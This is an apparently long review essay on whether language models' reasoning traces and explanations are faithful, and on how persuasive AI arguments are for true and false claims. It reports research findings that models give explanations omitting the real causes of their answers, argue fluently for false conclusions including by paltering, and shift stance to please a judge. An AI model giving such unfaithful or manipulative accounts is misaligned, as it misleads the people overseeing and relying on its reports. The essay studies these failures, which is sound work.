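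The measure of this effect compares how fast the probe and the reader of the text gained accuracy as the trace went on. A value near zero means that both improved at about the same rate, as they should if the model is working out the answer in the text. R1 scored 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions. The contrast was weaker for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 and 0.227, so even on a hard question the model may not be working out its answer in the visible reasoning.

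Some of R1's visible hesitation reflected real uncertainty. Backtracking, reconsideration and sudden realisations appeared less than half as often per step in traces where the probe was highly confident throughout. But the researchers found no consistent order in which the text and the internal state changed, so they could not say that a written change of mind generally follows an internal one.

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested five small models on yes-or-no questions. Their probes predicted most answers before the model had written any reasoning, except in logical deduction, where writing out the reasoning generally helped the models most. Being able to predict an answer early does not show that the model was committed to it, so the researchers also pushed the activations towards the opposite answer while the model wrote. The answers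 often flipped, and did so more often than after an equally strong push in an unrelated direction.

When models were pushed toward a different answer, their explanations changed to support it. One model had answered a sports question correctly, but after the push its explanation supported the opposite answer with the false claim that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In other cases, the premises were true but the conclusion did not follow from them.

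Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues found much the same in *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026), where models had to decide whether to use a software tool. A user asked a model to play the song "Baby Shark" when the only available tool set the volume. The model first explained, correctly, that it could not play music. After the researchers pushed its activations towards using a tool, its reasoning ended with a decision to set the volume to 100.

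Both experiments used small models and interfered with them in ways a ministry would not. They show that a model can argue fluently for a conclusion that something other than its stated reasons determined, but not how often this happens in ordinary use. A screening recommendation could resemble either kind of question in the *Reasoning Theater* experiment. The training data probably included many articles for and against screening, and the model may lean one way as soon as it is given the question. But comparing a dozen trials takes several steps, and *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that a trace tends to be faithful when the model needs the trace to perform well.

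Even when a model's answer depends on its written reasoning, that reasoning may omit some causes of the answer. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) identified internal features that five models used both when they answered directly and when they reasoned first. Removing these features made the answer less probable, so they helped cause it, but the written reasoning did not always mention the concepts that the features represented.

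### Predicting the answer to a slightly different question

If a doctor says that she sent a patient for tests because of his age, a colleague can predict that she would not have sent a younger man with the same symptoms. A faithful explanation should help people make this kind of prediction. Mayne, Kang and colleagues built a test on this idea in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) and ran it on 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

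The model first answers a question, such as whether a patient with a given profile has heart disease, and explains its answer. The researchers then pick a similar case from the same data. In most of the datasets, the two cases differ in at most two details. A second model, the predictor, sees the original question, the original answer and the new case, and guesses how the first model will answer the new case. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it. The first model then answers the new case, and the researchers check which guesses were right.

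They call their measure normalized simulatability gain, or NSG:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The denominator is the largest improvement possible. For GPT-5.2, the predictors were right 72.5% of the time without the explanation and 82.05% with it. The explanation added 9.55 of the 27.5 points left to gain, so the NSG is about 35%. An NSG of 100% would mean perfect prediction with the explanation, zero would mean the explanation didn't help, and a negative value would mean it made predictions less accurate.

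Across 7,000 pairs of cases on health, business and ethics, every model had a positive score, from 11% to 37%. Very small models scored lowest. Among the commercial models, size made no clear difference, and more reasoning before the answer helped little or not at all. In the family of models whose full traces the researchers could read, the explanation written for the user predicted behaviour better than the trace. Young's keyword search favoured the trace, but the two results are compatible, because a trace may mention more of the influences on an answer while a short explanation makes it easier to see which ones are important to it.

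A positive score could mean only that any sensible explanation helps a predictor. To check, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different company's model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations scored higher in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of NSG, which suggests that models have some knowledge of themselves that other models lack. But the replacements still provided roughly nine tenths of the benefit in every family. For GPT-5 models, they scored 31.7%, compared with 35.9% for the models' own explanations. Most of the benefit could therefore come from a good guess about why a model would give that answer.

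Between 5.8% and 15.1% of the explanations were what the researchers call highly misleading, meaning all five predictors guessed wrong after reading them. This includes cases they might have got wrong anyway. The rate was about 7% for the leading models. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white woman who had never married earned more than $50,000, and gave her executive job as the main reason. It predicted the opposite for a divorced Black woman with the same job, age and education, although its first explanation had not mentioned race or marital status. Across the income questions, changes in education or occupation went with misleading explanations more often than changes in race, sex or age did, so this case was not typical.

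### How far the two readings conflict

Barez and colleagues hold that a chain of thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for a trustworthy account of how a model works. They argue that the architecture may be the cause, because a network computes along many paths at once and a text can follow only one. A revised version of *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) still describes the core problem as misplaced trust. Mayne and colleagues argue that explanations contain enough information about a model's criteria to be worth keeping.

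Noah Siegel is an author of both papers, and their positions are closer than their titles suggest. Barez and colleagues object to accepting an explanation without further checks. Mayne and colleagues measure what explanations contribute on average and warn that an average may not be enough where safety is critical. An explanation can improve most predictions and still be badly wrong about the case a panel has to decide.

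They also disagree partly because they use the word "faithful" differently. Barez and colleagues call an explanation faithful only if it accurately reports the decision process and the reasoning is correct. By that definition, if an AI misread a trial and explained exactly how the misreading led to its conclusion, its explanation would be unfaithful. The panel has good reason to keep the two requirements separate, because it needs an accurate report of a bad inference to find the mistake.

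The tests support different conclusions. A planted hint can prove that an explanation omitted a particular cause, but it cannot measure how often this happens in normal use, because the researchers choose the hints. A probe shows when an answer became readable but gives little evidence of why the model favoured it. A high NSG shows that explanations help people predict a model's answers to similar questions, at least when the model has no reason to misreport its criteria. Mayne and colleagues leave open whether this holds when the model does have such a reason.

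### A mistake or a difference in values

The altered cases in Mayne and colleagues' test included moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. In one, a car carrying four men has lost its brakes. It can continue into a barrier and kill the men, or swerve and kill four women crossing on a red light. GPT-5.2 chose to continue. Its stated reasons were that both options kill four people and that a car should generally keep its course instead of actively steering into pedestrians.

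The researchers then swapped the victims' sexes and changed nothing else. A principle against active measures supports the same choice in both versions, but GPT-5.2 now chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similar explanation and made the same switch. Both models chose the option that killed the men each time.

Someone who read only the first explanation would have prepared to argue about whether steering into people is worse than failing to steer away from them. Philosophers take that question seriously, but the models' answers do not seem to have depended on it. The models may have given weight to the victims' sex, which the explanations did not offer as a reason. Or they may have had no stable preference. Each model answered each version only once, and a model that chose at random would continue in the first version and swerve in the second a quarter of the time. To tell a preference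 from chance, the researchers would have to ask each version many times.

Explanations were least useful on these dilemmas. The average NSG was 6.0%, compared with 42.8% for questions about diabetes, and for some of the smaller models the explanations made predictions worse. The dilemmas differ from the medical questions in many ways, so the gap may not come from their moral content alone. But *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) reported a similar result. It sorted models' moral justifications by how principled they sounded, using the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development, and found that a justification's stage did not determine which action the model chose.

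The screening panel should therefore be careful with the part of the five pages that deals with values. Suppose the AI writes that the panel gives too little weight to false alarms. That may be why it disagrees, or it may be a respectable justification for a conclusion it reached because it misread a trial or was influenced by the ministry's remark about savings. Asking the AI how much weight it gives to false alarms only produces another explanation, so the panel can learn more by changing the question.

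Suppose that, on the panel's reading of all the trials, screening 10,000 people prevents five deaths and causes 1,000 false alarms, or 200 for each death prevented. These numbers are invented. The panel could send the AI altered versions of the ministry's request:

| Change to the request | If the AI now keeps the programme | If the AI still ends it |
|---|---|---|
| State that screening prevents five deaths and causes 1,000 false alarms | Its view of the benefit was probably decisive | It would probably end the programme even with the benefit the panel sees |
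| State that screening prevents five deaths and causes only 250 false alarms | It accepts 50 false alarms per death prevented | It is stricter still, or something else drives the answer |
| Keep the original evidence and remove the remark about savings | The remark probably mattered | The remark was probably not decisive on its own |

If the AI ends the programme at 1,000 false alarms and keeps it at 250, its limit is somewhere between 50 and 200 false alarms for each death prevented. Further cases would narrow the range, and the panel could compare the result with its own limit. If the AI still ends the programme when there are no false alarms, then false alarms did not determine its answer, whatever is written about them in the five pages.

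The closest parallel to swapping the sexes is changing something the AI's stated principle treats as irrelevant. If the AI objects to 200 false alarms per death prevented in a programme for women, it should object equally to a programme for men with the same figures and the same follow-up tests. If it doesn't, its explanation has left something out.

The panel would have to repeat each request several times, because the answers may vary. It would also have to change more than one detail at a time, because Mayne and colleagues criticise single-change tests for missing factors that matter only in combination. For example, the remark about savings might affect the AI's answer only when the benefit already looks doubtful. They also warn against cases that could not occur in reality, and a screening test that gives three quarters fewer false alarms while finding exactly as many cancers may be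 one.

The weight an AI gives to false alarms can be measured and still reflect a factual mistake. An AI that believes false alarms usually lead to surgery will treat them as serious harms, and the panel could take this for a difference in values when the AI is only wrong about what happens to patients. The panel can check by describing a typical false alarm in the request, such as two weeks of worry and one further scan. If the AI then accepts many more false alarms per death prevented, at least part of the disagreement was about facts.

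The panel can also test a stated reason by pointing out a suspected mistake in it. If the panel tells the AI that the trials it excluded were randomised after all, and the AI reaches the same conclusion for a new reason, the first reason may have played no part. Barez and colleagues similarly treat a stated reason as irrelevant if the model gives the same answer after that reason is replaced with its opposite. This criterion is a little too strict for recommendations like this one, because a doctor with three good reasons to operate may still want to operate after losing one, and models can also reach the same answer by several routes.

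### Sound arguments that were not the real reasons

An argument can be sound without being the model's real reason, as in the version of the screening case where a mention of savings swayed the AI. Barez and colleagues give an example from arithmetic. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 partly by using something like a memorised table for numbers near 36 and near 60. When asked how it got the answer, it describes adding the digits and carrying the one. That is a false account of what the model did, but the method is correct and gives 95.

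Barez and colleagues also describe a medical example, which they attribute to people who think faithfulness matters less. A model might find the right diagnosis by copying it from similar cases in its training data, then justify it from textbook knowledge. A doctor can still confirm the diagnosis by checking the textbook reasoning against the patient. Barez and colleagues reply that such explanations can encourage too much trust and hide systematic biases. The danger is greatest with the next patient, who may resemble the training cases in a way that has nothing to do with the disease. Because the model didn't use the textbook reasoning to reach the first diagnosis, that reasoning gives the doctor no reason to trust the next one.

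Measurements also suggest that faithfulness is separate from correctness. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistently clear link between its measures of faithfulness and whether the answer was right. In Mayne and colleagues' results, explanations were most useful for predicting answers about diabetes, but GPT-5.2 answered only about 65% of those questions correctly.

A reader who checks an argument can sometimes catch a false conclusion without knowing what led the model to it. When Cox and colleagues pushed their models into wrong answers, a careful reader could look for a false premise or a conclusion that did not follow. A deductive argument with a false conclusion always has at least one of these flaws, but arguments about screening are rarely deductive. In "Three large trials found no benefit, so there is probably none," the premise can be true and the inference reasonable,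 and the conclusion can still be wrong.

People also give reasons that did not produce their choices. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

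Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour using common ideas about what would plausibly cause it, so an observer could have given much the same explanation. Mayne and colleagues' comparison is only loosely similar, but in it an outside model's explanation was nearly as useful as the model's own. Experts' stated reasons may also differ from their real ones, and some analysts have even repeated an AI agent's arguments as their own. A panel member who says she trusts the older trials because of their size may trust them because she helped to run one. The panel could test its own members, as well as the AI, on its altered cases and see whether their recommendations change at the number of false alarms they say they would accept.

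## How well models argue for true and for false conclusions

Researchers measure a model's truth advantage by having it argue for the right answer in some cases and the wrong answer in others, then comparing how often each kind of argument convinces people. If the two rates are equal, being convinced by the model is no evidence that its claim is true.

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, came close to measuring both rates directly. People took a quiz of ten two-option questions for money while a chat partner tried to influence their answers. The partner was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned money for succeeding. The study randomly assigned the partner to argue for the right or the wrong answer on each question.

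Quiz takers followed Claude 88.6% of the time when it argued for the right answer and 45.7% of the time when it argued for the wrong one. The apparent likelihood ratio is about 1.9 (about 2.4 for the human persuaders), but many people would have picked the right option whatever Claude wrote, since those who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of the questions right. Compared with this group, Claude's true arguments raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points and its false ones lowered it by 15.1. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI systems* (2024) reports a similar loss of 14 points among people judging news headlines.

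The two shifts are hard to compare because accuracy had less room to rise than to fall. In a crude model, people taking the quiz alone either knew an answer or guessed at random. They then knew about 40% of the answers and guessed the other 60%, getting half of those right. If Claude affected only the guesses, its true arguments corrected about 41% of the wrong ones, and its false arguments changed about 51% of the right ones to wrong answers. Under these assumptions, the apparent advantage of true arguments came entirely from what people already knew.

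Prior knowledge helped in the quiz because it mostly favoured the correct answers. When an AI is right to reject the expert view, the experts' beliefs favour the wrong conclusion, so the panel can't use the quiz's ratio of 1.9.

### Conspiracy theories, for and against

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) recruited undecided people to reduce the influence of prior opinion. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. To take part, they had to rate their belief in it between 25 and 75 on a scale from 0 to 100. They then chatted with a model instructed to argue for or against the theory. In three of the experiments, the model was also allowed to invent evidence. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so the model arguing against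 a theory was nearly always arguing for a true conclusion.

| Model | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 13.6 points | 12.1 points |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

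Neither side had a consistent advantage except when the model had to be accurate. In the first two experiments, people rated the arguments for the theories as stronger than the arguments against them, and as containing more new information. They rated the two as about equally unbiased. A reader who trusted whichever case seemed better argued would have leaned towards the false side.

Average shifts don't give likelihood ratios, though, and they hide a difference in how often people changed their minds by a large amount. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the model argued against the theory, but only 7% did when it argued for it. A shift that large was therefore some evidence that the model was on the true side, with a likelihood ratio of about 2.3. It must have felt like much stronger evidence. Someone who starts at 50% and moves 40 points ends at 90%, but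 a ratio of 2.3 justifies only 70%. Costello and colleagues had not planned this comparison, but the same pattern appeared with the newer models.

In the first experiment, after the model had argued for a theory, a second, corrective conversation lowered participants' belief in it by 19.2 points, to slightly below where it had started. But the correcting model had the full transcript, including the first model's instructions, and was told to rebut every false claim. The participants had also just read that the AI might have deceived them. A panel reading a screening report has no such transcript and hasn't been told that there is anything to correct.

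The accuracy instruction had the largest effect. It cut the rise in belief from 11.9 points to 4.6, while arguments against conspiracy theories stayed almost as persuasive. Among the checkable claims supporting a conspiracy theory, the share that were plainly false fell from 22.8% to 5.9%. In about 15% of conversations, the model did not argue for the theory as instructed, and often ended up arguing against it while setting out the facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. When the model did argue for the theory, it had 64% of its earlier effect on belief.

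The model could raise belief in the theory with claims that were mostly true. Even in the most accurate quarter of the conversations where it was instructed to be accurate, belief rose by about five points. This is paltering (misleading people with true statements), the clever arguer's method, and checking every reference would not expose it.

When told to argue for a theory, GPT-5.2 argued against it 62.5% of the time and declined outright 15.6% of the time, and belief in the theory fell by 14.0 points on average. The three other models in the experiment usually complied. A developer can evidently build a model that mostly won't promote claims of this sort.

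People were also more careful about what they would say in public. In the last experiment, they wrote a mock social media post before and after the chat and rated how likely they were to share it. Arguments against a conspiracy theory changed what they would post far more than arguments for it did, although both had changed private belief by about the same amount. Perhaps a panel that has to publish its reasons would be similarly cautious, but closing a screening programme doesn't carry the embarrassment of publicly endorsing a conspiracy theory.

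### Persuading by volume

If readers find false arguments about as convincing as true ones, they may be responding partly to the number of factual claims, which two very large studies of political persuasion suggest matters a great deal. Neither study can measure whether arguments for true conclusions are more persuasive, because views on tax or immigration policy can't be scored as true or false, but in both the researchers checked the factual claims that the models made.

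In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 models try to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 issues. Supplying facts and evidence was the most effective of eight strategies. It moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Reframing the issue in moral terms did worse than the plain instruction, and tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point.

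They also trained a separate model to predict how much each possible reply would persuade the reader. At every turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 replies, and the reader saw the one predicted to be most persuasive. This best-of-many selection makes a convincing draft weaker evidence. With open-weight Llama models, the selection made conversations 2.3 points more persuasive and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

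The instruction to use facts lowered accuracy more. Under it, only 62% of the claims from a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Training does not always lower accuracy. When the researchers trained Llama models to imitate the most persuasive earlier conversations, accuracy rose by 4.9 points, but the models became no more persuasive.

The inaccurate claims were probably a by-product of making many claims. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. False claims also did not add to persuasiveness once the analysis controlled for the total number of claims. A model asked for 25 facts may run out of accurate ones.

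*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with skilled people in 18,978 conversations. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They helped choose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI systems still moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. When the aim was to get people to donate to Save the Children from a £1 bonus, the AI raised about 21p more per person than a neutral chat, while the canvassers raised about 7p more than the neutral chat.

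Forty-three of the debaters came back for coaching. They practised against the AI and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. This narrowed the gap to 4.1 points. The gap disappeared when the researchers slowed the AI down to human speed and cut its replies from 294 words to about 55. The number of checkable claims per conversation dropped from about 37 to 12.

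Readers also rated the slower, briefer AI's arguments about 12 points weaker on a 100-point scale. The panel may therefore think the five pages make a strong case partly because of their length. But the experiment changed length and speed together, so we can't tell which mattered more, and speed is irrelevant to a written report.

The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. This comparison covered only 13 experimental conditions and cannot prove that the claims caused the persuasion. But readers were poor at noticing errors. Their sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of inaccurate claims (a correlation of 0.05).

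### Questions people could judge for themselves

Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, chose questions that anyone is competent to answer, whereas most people know little about the details of a conspiracy theory or a tax proposal. One question asks where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the right answer is the bedroom. The researchers took 100 such questions from two common-sense tests, each with one right and one wrong answer, and had GPT-4o write one short argument for and one against each answer. People then rated how plausible each answer was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely).

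Arguments in favour raised the ratings of wrong answers by nearly half a point but lowered the ratings of right answers, by 0.26 points in one test and 0.44 in the other. Palta and colleagues suggest that arguing for something obvious implies that it might be in doubt. Arguments against an answer lowered ratings most when the answer was right, by more than a point. For example, the argument against the bedroom was that many people share theirs.

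The distance between the average ratings of right and wrong answers shows how well people told them apart:

| What people read with the answer | Gap on questions about social situations | Gap on general questions |
|---|---|---|
| No argument | 1.77 points | 1.94 points |
| An argument for the answer | 1.03 | 1.05 |
| An argument against it | 0.87 | 1.32 |
| Both | 0.97 | 1.46 |

People still rated right answers higher than wrong ones, but every kind of argument narrowed the gap, so the explanations made people worse at telling right from wrong. Some of the narrowing comes from the scale, because a rating of 4.4 has more room to fall than to rise. The ratings without arguments also come from an earlier study, and each answer's average comes from only five people. Still, the scale's upper limit can't explain why an argument for a wrong answer raised its rating and an argument against it lowered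 it.

The "right" answers in these common-sense tests are only the most plausible ones, so a clever arguer can nearly always describe circumstances in which another answer would be better. Many professional judgments are like this. The AI could always describe a type of patient for whom the panel's guideline is wrong, and the description could be accurate without the guideline being a bad one. However, a specialist who has spent years on screening trials may hold her views more firmly than people hold common-sense views.

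### Lay readers and fading effects

Most people in these experiments were paid online participants with no special knowledge of the subject. Weak evidence suggests that knowledge makes people harder to persuade. In the 2026 contest with debaters and other people, the AI's lead was 5.4 points among participants who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. Costello and colleagues found better-educated people slightly harder to persuade. Neither result shows how experts, such as oncologists, would respond to arguments in their own field.

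Nearly all the experiments used conversation, too. In the 2025 study, chatting with a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message from it. A report the panel reads once may therefore have less influence than these experiments suggest, unless the members ask the AI questions.

Most of the change in opinion did not last. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. The 2025 study had found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. This fading is reassuring for elections, where people may vote long after a conversation, but less so for a panel that votes a week after reading the report. Its members could return to their old opinions by the following year, after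 their guideline had already closed the programme.

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that getting people's attention is much harder than persuading them. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, sees no evidence of superhuman persuasion outside research studies. But both are writing about mass influence, and an AI already has the attention of a panel that must read its report because a ministry sent it.

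### When the model argues for its own conclusion

In almost all of this work, researchers told the model which side to argue. The AI in the screening case chose its own side, and nobody told it to invent evidence. The accuracy experiment suggests that arguments for false conclusions lose much of their persuasiveness when a model tries to stick to the facts.

However, some of that protection came from the model abandoning a theory that the facts plainly showed to be false, and GPT-5.2's resistance presumably also depended on recognising that the claim was false. An AI that has misread a trial lacks that protection and will argue for its mistake just as it would for a correct finding. Something similar may be true of people, since the human persuaders in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) did worst when they argued for claims they knew to be false.

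A model is also more likely to make mistakes where the evidence is confusing or points the wrong way, so the case for its wrong answer may be better than the case for a randomly chosen false claim. Wen's team trained models on human approval without instructing them to mislead, and readers still accepted most of the models' wrong answers about stories.

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) asked four models 300 questions without an agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas. They kept the 145 on which each model's opinion stayed stable when they reworded the question. The models then argued both for and against their own opinions, alone and in debates with one another, and another model judged the arguments. All four won more often when they defended the opinions they had given.

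This might be because sincerity makes a case more convincing, or because the debater and the judge already agreed. The judge chose the same side of a given question between 78% and 86% of the time, depending on the format, regardless of which debater argued for it. If models from different companies share many opinions, a debater defending its own view will often be defending the judge's view too. An AI that disagrees with a panel of experts would not have that advantage.

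A second comparison gave the opposite result. GPT-5 compared single arguments by the same model without knowing which side the model favoured, and rated the ones against the model's own opinion as clearer and more relevant. No human judged either comparison. The questions also had no right answers, so neither comparison can show whether models argue better for true conclusions. But the results give the panel little reason to treat polish as a sign that the AI holds the view it argues for.

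The models' choice of side was not very stable either. Before some of the debates, Carro and colleagues described the judge as someone likely to disagree with the model's opinion, then let the model choose which side to defend. The models often switched to the judge's side, which they rarely did without such a description. The goal in these debates was to win, so this is weaker evidence about a model that only gives advice. But a ministry that mentions savings also tells the AI something about its audience, and this might shift the advice in a similar way.

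An experiment closer to the panel's problem would collect a model's own answers to questions that experts have not yet settled but that later evidence will. The researchers would keep the answers that most experts reject, show the model's explanations for them to specialists, and wait to see which answers turn out to be right. The results would give the panel the likelihood ratio it needs. For screening, the wait could last fifteen years, and the model would be long out of date by then.

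## What explanations do to readers, from laypeople to specialists

The experiment the screening panel needs could take fifteen years, but researchers can run a cruder version in an afternoon. They collect a model's answers to questions with an answer key, keep some right and some wrong answers, and ask readers which to accept. The wrong answers are usually the model's own mistakes, not false claims that someone told it to defend. Dividing the share of right answers that readers accept by the share of wrong answers they accept gives the likelihood ratio of a reader's acceptance.

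### Five ways to present the same answers

Palod and colleagues, who distinguished persuasive from informative explanations, ran this kind of experiment on high school graduates. Each participant judged DeepSeek R1's answers to eight problems from a hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Half of the answers were correct. The participants knew enough science to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. They earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

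Five groups of 25 people saw R1's answer. The first group saw only the answer. The second also saw R1's full reasoning trace, the third a summary of the trace, the fourth a post-hoc explanation defending the answer, and the fifth a post-hoc explanation with arguments for and against it.

| What readers saw with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
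| Nothing else | 60.4% | 54.2% | 1.11 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 1.28 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 1.29 |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 1.39 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 1.44 |

All five ratios are small. A panel that gave the AI a 20% chance of being right should raise that to 22% on the weakest ratio and 27% on the strongest.

The one-sided explanation raised acceptance of right answers by 13.6 percentage points and of wrong answers by 3.8. The trace raised acceptance of right answers by 14.6 points and did not change acceptance of wrong ones. Both were therefore informative in this sample, as Palod and colleagues define the term, although the paper's abstract describes traces and one-sided explanations as persuasive but not informative.

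Palod and colleagues also report "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was highest (47.3%) among readers who saw no explanation and lowest (40.9%) among those who saw arguments for and against. Because half of all the answers were wrong, the likelihood ratio is the share of accepted answers that were right divided by the share that were wrong. For readers who saw no explanation, that is 52.7% divided by 47.3%, or 1.11. Palod and colleagues attribute the high figure to these readers' limited knowledge, which left them unable to judge an answer without an explanation. That is plausible, but it implies that the explanations gave readers something to judge by.

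The abstract's warning fits the screening panel better than it fits the experiment. Suppose that only 20 of every 100 recommendations that contradict the panel are right, and that a one-sided explanation shifts the panel's acceptance as much as it shifted the students'. The panel would then accept about three more right recommendations and about three more wrong ones. The explanation would still be weak evidence for each recommendation, but it would add about as many mistakes as successes because wrong recommendations outnumber right ones four to one.

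Under the same assumptions, arguments for and against would do better. Readers would accept one or two more right recommendations and about six fewer wrong ones. Palod and colleagues call this the only format that raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones, but in their table the summary also did both, by smaller amounts.

Chance could explain much of this, because each percentage rests on only about 100 judgments. A gap as large as the one between 54.2% and 46.9% would turn up about three times in ten even if the added arguments had no effect. The experiment also doesn't show that the two-sided explanation works better than the full trace, since readers judged 60.4% of answers correctly with either. Readers of the trace accepted more right answers and more wrong ones, so their acceptance was slightly weaker evidence that an answer was right, and their rejection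 slightly stronger evidence that it was wrong.

Still, a two-sided explanation is easy to try. A single model wrote both sides in one text, which is much simpler than a formal debate between models, and a ministry could request the same thing in one sentence.

Readers also said whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They found the one-sided explanation helpful 83% of the time, although a different model wrote it after R1 had answered, and R1's own trace helpful only 56.5% of the time.

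This feeling was very weak evidence that the answer was right. Half the answers in the set were right, and the published percentages imply that when readers found a one-sided explanation helpful, the answer was right about 51% of the time, a likelihood ratio of about 1.03. For the traces, the figure was 55%, a ratio of about 1.2. A panel member may finish the five pages feeling strongly that she understands the AI's thinking, but that feeling should hardly affect her view of the screening programme.

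### Whether readers can test the reasons

In a larger experiment, explanations made people rely more on the AI without making them more accurate. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict whether somebody's income was above a threshold or whether a student would pass a class. Participants saw a table of facts about the person and a prediction by GPT-4o. Three quarters also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation.

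People who read a neutral explanation followed the AI more often than people who saw only its prediction, but they were no more accurate. An unplanned analysis suggests this is because the explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones, though every group still followed right predictions more often than wrong ones. Telling participants whether they had been correct after each of twenty decisions did not solve the problem.

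The researchers expected more persuasive explanations to lower accuracy, but they found no significant drop. The extremely persuasive explanations may have put people off, since reliance levelled out and decisions took longer.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Explanations raised the share of right advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. If everyone who did not override the wrong advice followed it, the likelihood ratio rose from 1.17 to 1.20.

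The result was very different for logic questions. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 80 university students ten questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. ChatGPT-5 had answered six of them correctly. Students who saw only its answers got 48.5% right, less than the 60% they would have got by copying it every time. Students who also saw its explanations got 72.5% right, more than the AI itself.

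The explanations helped students accept the AI's right answers and correct its wrong ones. Students chose its right answers 89.2% of the time with an explanation and 62.5% without one. They replaced its wrong answers with the right one 47.5% of the time with an explanation and 27.5% without. The other 52.5% of the time, students with explanations either accepted the AI's wrong answer or chose a different wrong one, so they accepted at most 52.5% of its wrong answers. Their likelihood ratio, the rate of accepting right answers divided by the rate of accepting wrong ones, was therefore at least 1.7. For students without explanations, the ratio was at least 0.86.

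The difference may be due to whether readers could check the explanation's steps. An LSAT question comes with everything needed to answer it. If the explanation rejects an option because the passage never mentions cost, the reader can reread the passage. She can't check a prediction about a student's grades this way. The explanation may say that five to ten hours of study a week makes a pass likely, but she already had that number in the table and has nothing that shows how much weight it deserves.

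Palod and colleagues' exam problems fall in between. Their steps can be checked, but mostly by people with more training than the participants had, and the ratios were modest.

Two other experiments by Cohen and colleagues suggest that the test must also be easy. Both used puzzles in which people work out the missing picture in a grid of shapes. In one experiment, 27 students answered each puzzle three times: alone, after seeing the AI's answer, and after seeing an explanation as text or a heat map. Seeing the answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8% but barely changed their average confidence on a five-point scale. Seeing the explanation then raised their confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 without improving their accuracy, which was 48.8%.

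In the other experiment, students with a written explanation agreed with the AI's right answers 84.2% of the time but corrected only 16.2% of its wrong ones. They may have agreed with the AI about as often when it was wrong as when it was right, a ratio as low as 1.0. Students could have checked an explanation by counting shapes, but Cohen and colleagues suggest that turning words back into shapes and positions takes a lot of mental effort, and perhaps few did.

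This account doesn't explain why another group of LSAT students, who read explanations written by human experts, got only 55.5% right even though they could check those explanations against the same passages. The LSAT and puzzle experiments also used different models and had only 20 students in each group, so Cohen and colleagues do not claim to know which factor made the difference. To find out, somebody would have to write two explanations for each answer in one set of AI answers, one with steps that readers can test and one without.

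If testability does matter, the panel should judge different parts of the screening report differently. It can look up whether a trial was randomised almost as easily as the student can reread a passage. The claim that better treatment has made the older trials irrelevant is closer to the prediction about grades, because the panel may know every fact behind it and still have no way to test whether the AI has weighed those facts correctly.

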